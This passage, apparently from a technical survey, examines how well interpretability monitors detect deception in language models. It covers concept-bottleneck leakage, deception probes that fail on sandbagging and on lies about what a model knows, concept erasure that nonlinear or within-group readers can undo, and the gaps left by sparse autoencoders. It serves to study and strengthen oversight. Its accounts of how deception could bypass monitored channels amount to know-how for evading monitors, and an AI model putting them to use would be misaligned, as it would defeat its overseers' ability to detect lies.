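The independence loss squares the covariance between each coordinate of k and each coordinate of u and adds up the results. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* describes the aim as keeping the two representations from encoding redundant information. Like the decorrelation penalty in the image experiments, it removes only linear redundancy, and Guide Labs gives a reason for this choice. Since the three parts add up and the output layer is linear, the covariance between the known and discovered contributions to a logit is

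W_yᵀ Cov(k,u) W_y

If Cov(k,u) is zero, these contributions are uncorrelated for every token in the vocabulary. This property is sensible for dividing a logit's credit between k and u, because neither contribution can then be linearly predicted from the other. However, zero covariance does not establish that u lacks the concept.

Treat k and u as single numbers for a moment. Let k be 1 when the model is deceiving its user and 0 when it is not, with equal probability. Let s be +1 or −1 at random, independently of k, and let u = s × k. The average of s is zero, so

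Cov(k,u) = E[s k²] − E[k] E[s k] = 0

Yet |u| equals k, so anyone who ignores the sign of u can read off the concept perfectly.

A model with a linear output layer can still use a copy like this, because the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, is not linear. Suppose that some tests have failed and the model must output one of three words. "Passed" has a logit of 5u, "succeeded" has −5u, and "failed" has a constant 3. When u is 0, the model outputs "failed" with a probability of 91%. When u is +1 or −1, it outputs one of the two false words with a probability of 88%. The random sign affects only which false word is more likely. The known concept contributes nothing to these logits, so removing it would not stop the deception. The known score is still correct in this example, so no bypass has occurred, but the behaviour no longer depends on the monitored channel.

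There is no evidence that Steerling has learned such a code. An ordinary linear copy can also go almost unpenalized when the concept is rare. If u contains a perfect copy of a yes/no concept that is present with probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a concept present half the time and about 0.0001 for one present in 1 token of 10,000. The loss squares the covariance, so the rare concept adds about six million times less to the loss.

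The size of the loss is also hard to interpret. Halving u cuts the loss to a quarter without removing any information. As printed, the formula makes the loss grow in proportion to the number of masked tokens when the covariance is fixed. Comparisons between training stages are meaningful only if the scale of u and the number of masked tokens stay similar.

The loss was near zero for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two changes made around the same time: heavier masking of the input and less teacher forcing. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on timing, and the small test models had shown no such effect. In mid-training, the team masked the input less heavily and added a second penalty on covariance between the known concepts and the leftover term. The table shows the results.

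| After this stage | Independence loss (lower is better) | Concept contribution | Alignment of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.91 | 0.85 | 3.73 |
| Mid-training | 1.55 | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Instruction tuning | 2.86 | 0.89 | 3.81 |

Instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, nearly doubled the independence loss. The paper's text describes this as a decrease, but attributes it to greater overlap between known and discovered concepts, which is consistent with an increase. Concept contribution and alignment improved at the same time, so someone monitoring the instruction-tuned model with only those two measures would miss the growing overlap.

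### Steering as evidence of causal effect

A forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, raised a different concern, that training scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The exact split partly addresses this, because each known concept adds its stated amount to each logit. But those amounts might be small, or other parts might compensate when someone changes them. The module also comes after the last transformer layer, so earlier layers may have determined the decision without using any known score.

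The best available reply comes from steering, in which researchers add a concept's embedding to push the model towards that concept and then look at what it writes. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. A language-model judge scored how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was, both on a scale of 0 to 2 according to Guide Labs' published instructions for the judge. Steering clearly changed the text, raising the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowering the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

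Guide Labs' later paper reports that, after pretraining, steering the model often failed for less common concepts. For roughly a third of these, the concept's own score stayed near zero no matter how strongly the team injected its embedding, so an operator reading that score would not have known that anyone had added the concept. Guide Labs explains that training had not included injected embeddings. The result shows that injecting a concept does not always raise its score, as in the constructed example with a score of 0.03. It does not demonstrate a bypass, because later layers may also have altered the embedding before it reached the module, and the paper does not say whether the steered texts expressed the concept.

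To address the failure, Guide Labs injected concept embeddings during four short phases of mid-training and added two losses. One rewarded a high score for the injected concept, and the other rewarded words characteristic of it. In a test on 72 random concepts, mid-training raised the average concept score from 1.072 to 1.247 and quality from 0.972 to 1.064. Naming the concept in the prompt had given the pretrained model a concept score of 0.908 and a quality score of 1.588, so steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced lower-quality text.

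Steering of this kind shows that a concept's embedding can produce the matching text, but not that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the concept's score. The injection changes the activation before the module computes any scores, so steering might work just as well if the known scores had no influence. Tests that remove a concept are more relevant, but Guide Labs' main removal method also lowers the logits of words associated with the concept. Text about tenancy law might therefore lose its legal vocabulary even if other parts of the activation still carried the topic. Removing deception is even harder to test, since a lie need not contain any characteristic words.

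### Harmful requests and the unlabelled concepts

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) includes a test on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from WildGuard, a safety dataset. The base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. Guide Labs then suppressed selected concepts and copied the pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the model's response. Together, these changes reduced the rate to 29%, lower than that of a similarly sized Llama model after training on 10,000 corrective examples.

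This result is useful for control, but it does not test the labelled channels as monitors, because overwriting a whole pattern of scores can force a refusal regardless of which concepts would have produced the harmful answer. Guide Labs also gives no concept scores for the harmful answers that remained. A monitor could still have caught those answers if their harm-related scores were high. Low scores would point to a possible bypass, and the next step would be to look for the cause in u and ε. None of the tests described here concerned deception.

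An auditor could also search the discovered concepts for harmful ones. Guide Labs names each discovered concept by looking at the tokens that its embedding promotes most. These concepts include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken Unicode. A language model rated the discovered concepts about as crisp and useful as the known ones, but they were somewhat less coherent by measures computed from the model that learned them. Most also had low ratings for controversial content.

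This search is worth doing because it might find a discovered concept for, say, weapons vocabulary, though it is much less likely to find one for deception, which has no vocabulary of its own. Low average ratings across 100,000 concepts would not rule out a few that matter. Guide Labs also shows that known and discovered embeddings form separate groups on a two-dimensional map, but two concepts with very different embeddings can still be active on exactly the same inputs, so an auditor would have to compare scores across inputs to find duplicates.

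The standard that Guide Labs set for itself does not call for such a comparison. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a model counts as inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions:

1. The variables that explain an output are part of the computation that produces it.
2. The explanation predicts what happens when someone edits those variables.
3. The edited states resemble states that the model encountered in training.
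4. Each variable's description accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. Together, the variables account for a large enough share of the output.

A model could meet all five conditions while u held a second copy of the deception concept, because none of them requires information about a concept to stay within that concept's own channel. Guide Labs states that its standard applies only to specified questions about an output and does not promise to make the whole model understandable. For a monitor, though, the missing condition is more important than some of the five.

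### Sparse autoencoders with labelled slots

The critical forum post describes Steerling as basically a sparse autoencoder placed in front of the output layer. The comparison is helpful, although developers usually fit sparse autoencoders to finished models, whereas Steerling learned its concepts along with everything else. Methods such as AlignSAE and Concept-SAE reserve some of an autoencoder's components, or slots, for labelled concepts and leave the rest free. In its simplest form, a design of this kind minimises

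‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_j| + μ L_c

Here ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation h, z_j is the strength of free feature j, and L_c penalises slots that disagree with their labels. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms. The labels are used to train only the autoencoder and leave the underlying model unchanged, as when training a probe.

The second term, the sparsity penalty, gives this design an advantage over a plain side path. If a slot already represents a concept fully, a copy among the free features raises the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training discourages the copy.

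The incentive reverses when the slot misses the concept. Suppose an activation contains a concept's direction with strength 1, but the slot reads 0.1. If no free feature represents the missing 0.9, the squared error is 0.81. With λ = 0.1, the optimal strength for a free feature pointing in the same direction is 0.85. The error is then 0.05² = 0.0025 and the penalty 0.085, for a total of 0.0875. Training therefore strongly favours a free feature that activates on exactly the inputs where the slot fails. Such a feature could be valuable to an auditor because it would mark the monitor's errors, though it might be a nuisance for someone who wants a tidy set of concepts.

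An auditor would have to test for these features directly, because high slot accuracy and successful slot edits would not reveal whether they exist. The test would be to collect inputs where the concept is present but its slot has a low value, along with similar inputs that lack the concept, and train a classifier on the free features to distinguish the two groups. The part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct needs the same check, because it plays the role of Steerling's leftover term. If the classifier succeeds, deleting the relevant features from the activation would show whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

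A negative result would be less conclusive. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work showing that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn different features, so a concept that is hard to find among the free features of one autoencoder may be easy to find in another fitted to the same model.

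## Probes and concept erasure in ordinary language models

Most activation monitors in use are probes on language models that nobody trained to route information through named concepts. A probe's direction is therefore only the part of the activation that someone has learned to read. Researchers have studied how much this leaves out by testing probes in new situations and by deleting the directions the probes use.

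### Fitting a deception probe

The hard part of training a deception probe is finding examples that differ only in deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used instruction pairs, a method that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In a system prompt, the researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They write the same statement, such as one about the blue whale, into the model's reply in both cases. They discard the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false, and keep the residual stream at one layer for the rest. They then use logistic regression to fit a linear probe with score p, minimising the average of −log p over the deceptive examples and −log(1 − p) over the honest ones, plus a penalty on large weights.

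Because both replies in a pair have the same words, the probe can learn only from the prompt's effect on the activations. Its label strictly means "someone told the model to deceive", which is a stand-in for the concept an operator cares about. The stand-in worked surprisingly well at first. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on an evaluation).

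### Where deception probes fail to transfer

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. They also tried 23 narrower prompt pairs, such as ones about bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows the AUROC of the standard probe and of the best probe from a narrower pair on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Standard prompts | Best specific prompts |
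|---|---|---|
| Game in which the model must lie convincingly | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

On the last dataset, the standard probe usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. The researchers chose the best specific prompts after seeing the results, so the right-hand column is an upper bound. When they instead picked one probe in advance for all ten datasets, the average AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations held the information and the standard probe used the wrong direction.

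One reason is that the training data rarely determine a single direction. About 200 statements under two prompts give roughly 400 examples, while the activation has thousands of dimensions, so many directions separate the training examples perfectly. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, showed that the choice among them matters. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC on sandbagging was only 0.606. They then restricted the probe to about 14 of the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone, but its AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging itself. Picking the 14 directions required labelled sandbagging examples, so the result does not provide a method for building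 a better monitor, but it does show that a usable direction was available in the training data and that ordinary fitting did not find it.

Deception probes fail most strikingly on lies about what a model knows. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open models produced. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it does know. The benchmark's standard probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, which means it usually gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers. A probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer generally scored the lies higher than the honest answers, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's alarm threshold. AUROC does not reveal this second failure because it compares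 the lies only with honest answers from the same dataset, whereas the threshold is based on replies to ordinary instructions.

Good rankings on this dataset can also have a trivial cause. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that checks whether the reply denies knowing the answer has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They had built several deception directions by subtracting the model's average activation in honest roles from its average activation in deceptive roles. At the middle layer, none of these directions separated the lies from the identically worded honest replies better than random directions could.

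They then built a direction for knowledge instead of deception. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply after 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference between the two average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The two sets of questions differ in topic and form, which may account for some of the effect. Where the direction works, though, the fact that makes the denial a lie can be read linearly from the activation, and directions trained on deceptive role-play miss it. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors in this comparison caught half the lies on any model.

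By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on the model Qwen recognised deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which are from different model families. It also reports that a deception probe transferred between languages, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones. However, the prompts asked for these lies, and Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe also did best on instructed lying. Instructed lying may well have a widely shared signature that other kinds of deception lack.

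In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators used deception probes to look for models that hid their abilities. One such model, Cedar, had clearly raised probe scores across many evaluations. Another, Oak, had probe scores no higher while sandbagging than after receiving the password that unlocked its full performance. The probes also flagged harmless models, and the investigators found no clean way to correct for this. In tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. They may have been detecting a persistent state of the model more than individual deceptive acts, which would be useful for auditing a model but much less useful for catching deception as it happens.

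These failures show false negatives, and often that a different probe could have read the concept elsewhere in the activation, but none yet demonstrates a bypass. Yoo and Skapars note that they did not delete the directions they found, so nobody knows whether the model's deception depended on them.

### Does a monitor read the cause?

In the October 2026 experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, described earlier, monitors predicted behaviour almost as well without the original computation. In the main task, the target models received a hint about which answer the user favoured, then judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the exchange and could read the model's stored states at every layer, so it was considerably more powerful than a linear probe.

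The substitute states came from a paraphrase, the original text packed into a single message, and an exact replay under a new system prompt. On Qwen3-14B, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 with the original states, 0.95 with each of the two substitutes that kept the wording, and 0.88 with the paraphrase. A much cruder predictor, the gap between the model's log-probabilities for its two possible answers, reached 0.92, and asking the model itself gave 0.64.

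We would expect the small gain from 0.95 to 0.96 if the monitors mostly detect situations in which a hint is likely to work, such as an anecdote on which the model has no firm view. But when the model is given the same words again, it may also recompute the internal states that caused its original answer, in which case the substitutes contain those states too. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to explain the gain.

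A further test gives some support to the first reading. The researchers trained monitors to predict, from runs without a hint, whether a hint would have changed the answer. Access to the original states again improved the predictions. These runs contained no hint whose effect the monitor could detect, so it must have relied on signs that the model was susceptible to hints.

A correlate of this kind is adequate for an operator as long as it keeps tracking the behaviour. Every predictor did worse on cases where paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference, and the AUROC of the log-probability gap fell by as much as 0.275. The original states helped more on these cases, so average AUROC understates their value where monitoring most depends on them.

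### Removing a concept's direction

Deleting a direction is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. The older method is iterative nullspace projection. A researcher fits a linear classifier for the concept, projects every activation onto the subspace where that classifier's score is constant, fits a new classifier to what remains, and repeats until the classifiers fail. Llorente-Saguer's test on harmful intent, described earlier, was in effect one round of this procedure. In amnesic probing, the researcher runs the rest of the model on the altered activations and measures how its behaviour changes. A control run removes the same number of random dimensions.

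The iterative method removes too much. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions and left no information about parts of speech that a linear classifier could use.

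LEACE rests on a simple equivalence: no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the concept's classes all have the same mean activation. Suppose the means are equal. A linear probe's average score is then the same number in every class. For any convex loss, which includes the one used in logistic regression, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score (this is Jensen's inequality). A probe that always outputs that one number therefore does at least as well. If the means differ, a probe along the difference does better than a constant. LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

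r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, this removes a single direction.

Conclusions about where a model uses a concept depend on the erasure method. When LEACE was used to erase parts of speech from a single layer of BERT, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. With the iterative method, the effect was largest at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues argue that the iterative method deletes so much that it is hard to attribute the effect to the concept.

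They also erased parts of speech at every layer of several larger models, fitting each layer's eraser after altering the layers before it. In LLaMA-7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions made no difference. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. For some models, the damage seems too large for that explanation alone. Pythia-6.9B's error rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, worse than the 2.66 expected from guessing by word-fragment frequencies alone. A model that had lost only grammatical information should do better than that, so the erasure probably also pushed the activations into states that the later layers could not handle.

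Every sentence involves parts of speech, so they are a poor model for deception. Belrose and colleagues called for tests that use narrower concepts and measure behaviour. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) applied both erasure methods to seven concepts in three language models but generated no responses afterwards, so it measured only what new linear probes could recover. It also tested a softer filter that shrinks a concept's directions without deleting them. New probes were 89.3% accurate both before and after filtering, because a probe can make up for smaller numbers with larger weights. Later layers may therefore still be able to read a concept after its directions have been shrunk.

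### A concept that linear probes cannot learn

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. In honest replies it is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), with equal probability, and in deceptive replies it is (0, 1) or (0, −1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so a linear probe fitted in the usual way learns to answer 0.5 every time. Every linear score also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each class is symmetrical about the origin. (A hand-picked rule such as "honest if x is above 0.5" gets three of the four points right, but minimising a convex loss will not find it.)

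The concept is nonetheless in plain view. |y| is 1 in every deceptive reply and 0 in every honest one, and a neural network needs only two units to compute it:

|y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y)

Suppose there is also a third number, which is 1 in deceptive replies and 0 in honest ones. A linear probe can detect deception perfectly from this number alone. If the two kinds of reply are equally common, LEACE sets the number to its average, 0.5, and leaves x and y unchanged because neither is correlated with deception. A linear probe then does no better than chance, but |y| still identifies every deceptive reply.

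A transformer's layers contain nonlinear units of this sort, so they may still use a concept after an auditor has erased it to the point where no linear probe can detect it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that a model's output can depend on a concept that no linear function of the model's activation can recover.

Nonlinear erasure tries to close this gap. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced nonlinear probes to near-random accuracy in some settings, but the concept became harder to recover only as the method removed more dimensions, which a model needs for other things. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes linear erasure as provable but incomplete and proposes an autoencoder with guarantees that hold under conditions on the whole population of inputs. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that,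 without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other content. They point out that, in the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### What linear readers can still recover

Even a linear classifier may recover an erased concept within a subset of the inputs. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested a classifier that predicted each person's profession. A measure of how much its predictions differed between men and women of the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they trained a new linear profession classifier on the representations with gender erased, the measure rose back to 0.158.

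He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain how this can happen. LEACE equalises the class means over all inputs together, and the means can still differ among inputs that share some other label. Take an agent whose messages are either test reports or something else. Suppose that 75% of its deceptive messages are test reports, compared with 25% of its honest ones, and that after erasure one coordinate has these values:

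| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other messages | 0 | −0.5 |

The honest mean is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, and the deceptive mean is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. A linear probe fitted to all the messages detects no difference between honest and deceptive ones, but a probe fitted only to the test reports separates honest reports from deceptive ones perfectly.

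He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the two labels are associated. If honest and deceptive messages had equal means both overall and within each message type, test reports and other messages would also have to have the same mean. A linear probe could then no longer distinguish the two types. An eraser that matches the overall means and keeps message type readable must therefore leave deception readable within at least one type.

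The experiments used image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. The erased attribute stayed readable within groups for all four models, and the overall test became more misleading as the attributes became more strongly associated. The experiments did not include the same test on language models, but the proof does not depend on the kind of model. An auditor who finds that a probe performs at chance after erasure should repeat the check separately for each important task or topic.

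Erased information can also return deeper in the network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a galaxy's spatial extent from the token average of the residual stream. After the next attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variation in that property, compared with 91.2% without erasure. LEACE's guarantee covered only the average, and the individual tokens still held enough information for the model to rebuild a linear representation. It is unclear whether language models rebuild concepts such as deception as quickly, but erasing a concept at one layer may not remove it from the model.

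### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An auditor who searches only a sparse autoencoder's features misses its reconstruction error, which later layers of the original model still receive. Developers can measure this error by the share of variance the reconstruction misses, or by how much the model's predictions worsen when it runs on the reconstruction alone. Both measures are averages, so they are weak evidence of whether the reconstruction preserves a rare concept. If a direction that encodes deception accounts for 1% of the variance, an autoencoder can reconstruct 99% of the variance and still omit that direction.

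*The Secret Agenda* (2025) gives a practical reason to test the error separately. It found that features automatically labelled as related to deception neither detected nor prevented clear cases of strategic lying, although features did show some distinguishing patterns in insider-trading scenarios. The paper suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that lying may arise from many features at once. A third possibility is that some of the relevant information lay in the error. The observations are preliminary and don't favour any of these explanations.

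### Probes in production

Developers who run probes on real traffic have mainly built them to detect misuse. Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looks for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores. In a month-long trial, the system monitored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms led to a flag, so an alarm from the probe alone is weak evidence of harm. These rates count only alarms, so they can't be used to estimate how much harmful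 content the system missed.

The probe did contribute something that text classifiers lacked. On about 7,000 test exchanges, its scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. This was true even though the probe had learned from labels that another text classifier produced. Reading more layers also helped. The best probe used every layer of the model, while most of the earlier examples in this section used one.

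Kramár and colleagues give fuller error rates for Google's probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code. All but one of the probes in the table were trained only on shorter prompts.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Misses, short prompts | Misses, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
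|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted mean in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The activations contained the information needed to detect the harmful request, but taking the mean of the token scores diluted it. If a harmful request of 100 tokens raises each of those tokens' scores by 50, it raises the mean over 900,000 tokens by less than 0.006. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the cost.

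The version with 10-token windows, which Google chose for further study, still missed 26% of attacks in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns of conversation. Miss rates are this high partly because the researchers chose to weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting the threshold, since attacks are rare and ordinary users are many. Passing about 8% of prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

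Kramár and colleagues tested only the monitoring of users' inputs, and they write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues state that no defence is perfectly robust, and their testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

The two-stage design also depends on misuse being visible in the text, which deception may not be. A request for help with a cyberattack is usually visible, so a second model can read the exchange and correct the probe. When a model falsely says that it doesn't know an answer, the transcript may be identical to an honest one. Al Zami and colleagues report that a language model acting as judge was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall but could not detect these lies. To catch them, the operator would be relying on the probe alone.

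## What a leakage measurement can and cannot prove

Suppose an auditor takes a model with a deception monitor, removes the monitored direction from the activations, and trains new probes on what is left. None of them detects deception better than chance. Their failure does not support the claim that the free capacity contains no information about deception.

If a probe predicts the concept C from the free part R with an average loss of L bits on new examples, then

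I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − L

For a concept that is present half the time, a probe loss of 0.4 bits proves that R holds at least 0.6 bits about it. A probe at chance has a loss of 1 bit, which proves only that R holds at least zero bits, as any R does.

### Information relative to a reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that a probe can measure more fairly. Let V be the set of functions a reader may use, such as all linear probes. H_V(C|R) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can reach when it sees R, and H_V(C) is the lowest it can reach without R. The usable information is

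I_V(R→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R)

Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be far lower for a smaller V. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no computation on a message can increase its mutual information with anything.

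One layer of a network can do the same for the next. In the earlier example of a concept that linear probes cannot learn, a linear reader gets zero usable bits from x and y, but the full bit once a layer has computed |y|. So a linear probe's failure at layer 10 doesn't show that layer 11 will fail to read the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures part of this difference as a "probe gap", the accuracy of a small neural network at some layer minus the accuracy of the model's output projection at the same layer. A large gap means the information is present in a form the output layer cannot yet read.

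A reader searching for error flags also needs the supervised score K. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the corresponding quantity, which is the information a given reader can use from one variable beyond what another supplies.

Naming V has an advantage, which is that absence becomes provable for that kind of reader. Xu and colleagues show that an estimate from N examples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

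4ℜ + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true usable information in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). B limits the size of the reader's log-probabilities, and ℜ measures how easily V can fit random labels. For linear probes with logits between −10 and 10, ℜ is at most about 10/√N. At 95% confidence, the margin is then about 0.43 bits with 100,000 examples and 0.04 bits with 10 million. The bound is conservative, but it suggests how weak a null result from a few hundred examples is.

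The guarantee also assumes that the auditor has found the best function in V. Logistic regression will find it, but training a neural network may not, so a neural probe can fail because it trained badly. A positive control helps check for this. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) tested whether a compressed model had lost exam knowledge or merely failed to express it. The paper first checked its linear probe on synthetic data, where the probe was 100% accurate when the answer was planted and near chance when it was not. On the compressed model, the probe was right 26.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% on the original model and 25% for guessing. The paper concluded that the knowledge was largely absent. Because the planted signal was linear, the control supports only the weaker conclusion that no strong linear signal remained. An auditor could also add weaker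 and weaker signals, including nonlinear ones, to the model's real activations and report the weakest that the probe detects.

### When a probe learns the task itself

A successful probe can also mislead. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word had a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

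| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe's accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar, because the probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) likewise found linear probes more selective than neural ones in modern language models. An auditor searching for hidden information needs more flexible probes, but those are also the most likely to find something that is not there.

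*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that low selectivity isn't always the probe's fault, because the activations may help with the random task, for instance by encoding which word is present. The control has to match the shortcut that the auditor suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. For deception, the equivalent control would shuffle labels within each prompt template, so that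 a probe gets no credit for recognising the template.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In its setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and must send the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. The total number of bits is small only if the probe learns the labels well from few examples.

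At ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so accuracy is a misleading measure of how well ELMo encodes grammar. Code length ranked the two sensibly, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. But the saving from a short code cannot on average exceed the mutual information, so this is another lower bound. A long code is weak evidence that little has leaked, because it shows only that the concept is hard to learn from the auditor's labelled examples. The model's later layers learned to use earlier ones from vastly more data, and may still be able to use the concept.

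### Why a sample cannot prove that there is no leak

One theorem about mutual information is easy to apply in the wrong direction. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the bound will with probability at least 96% be no larger than

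2 ln N + 5 nats

With a million samples, the largest lower bound the theorem allows is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits, even if the true figure is in the thousands. The theorem is therefore an obstacle to proving that a side path carries hundreds of bits about its input, but not to proving that it leaks a yes/no concept. Such a leak amounts to at most one bit, and even 50 samples allow a bound of 18 bits.

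Showing that there is no leak requires an upper bound on leakage. H(C) is always an upper bound, but data alone cannot give a tighter one when activations vary continuously. No two activations in the sample are then identical, so a table that lists each activation with its label fits the data perfectly. The sample cannot rule out an equally intricate rule that holds for all activations. An auditor can exclude such rules only by assuming that the relationship between activations and labels is reasonably smooth or simple.

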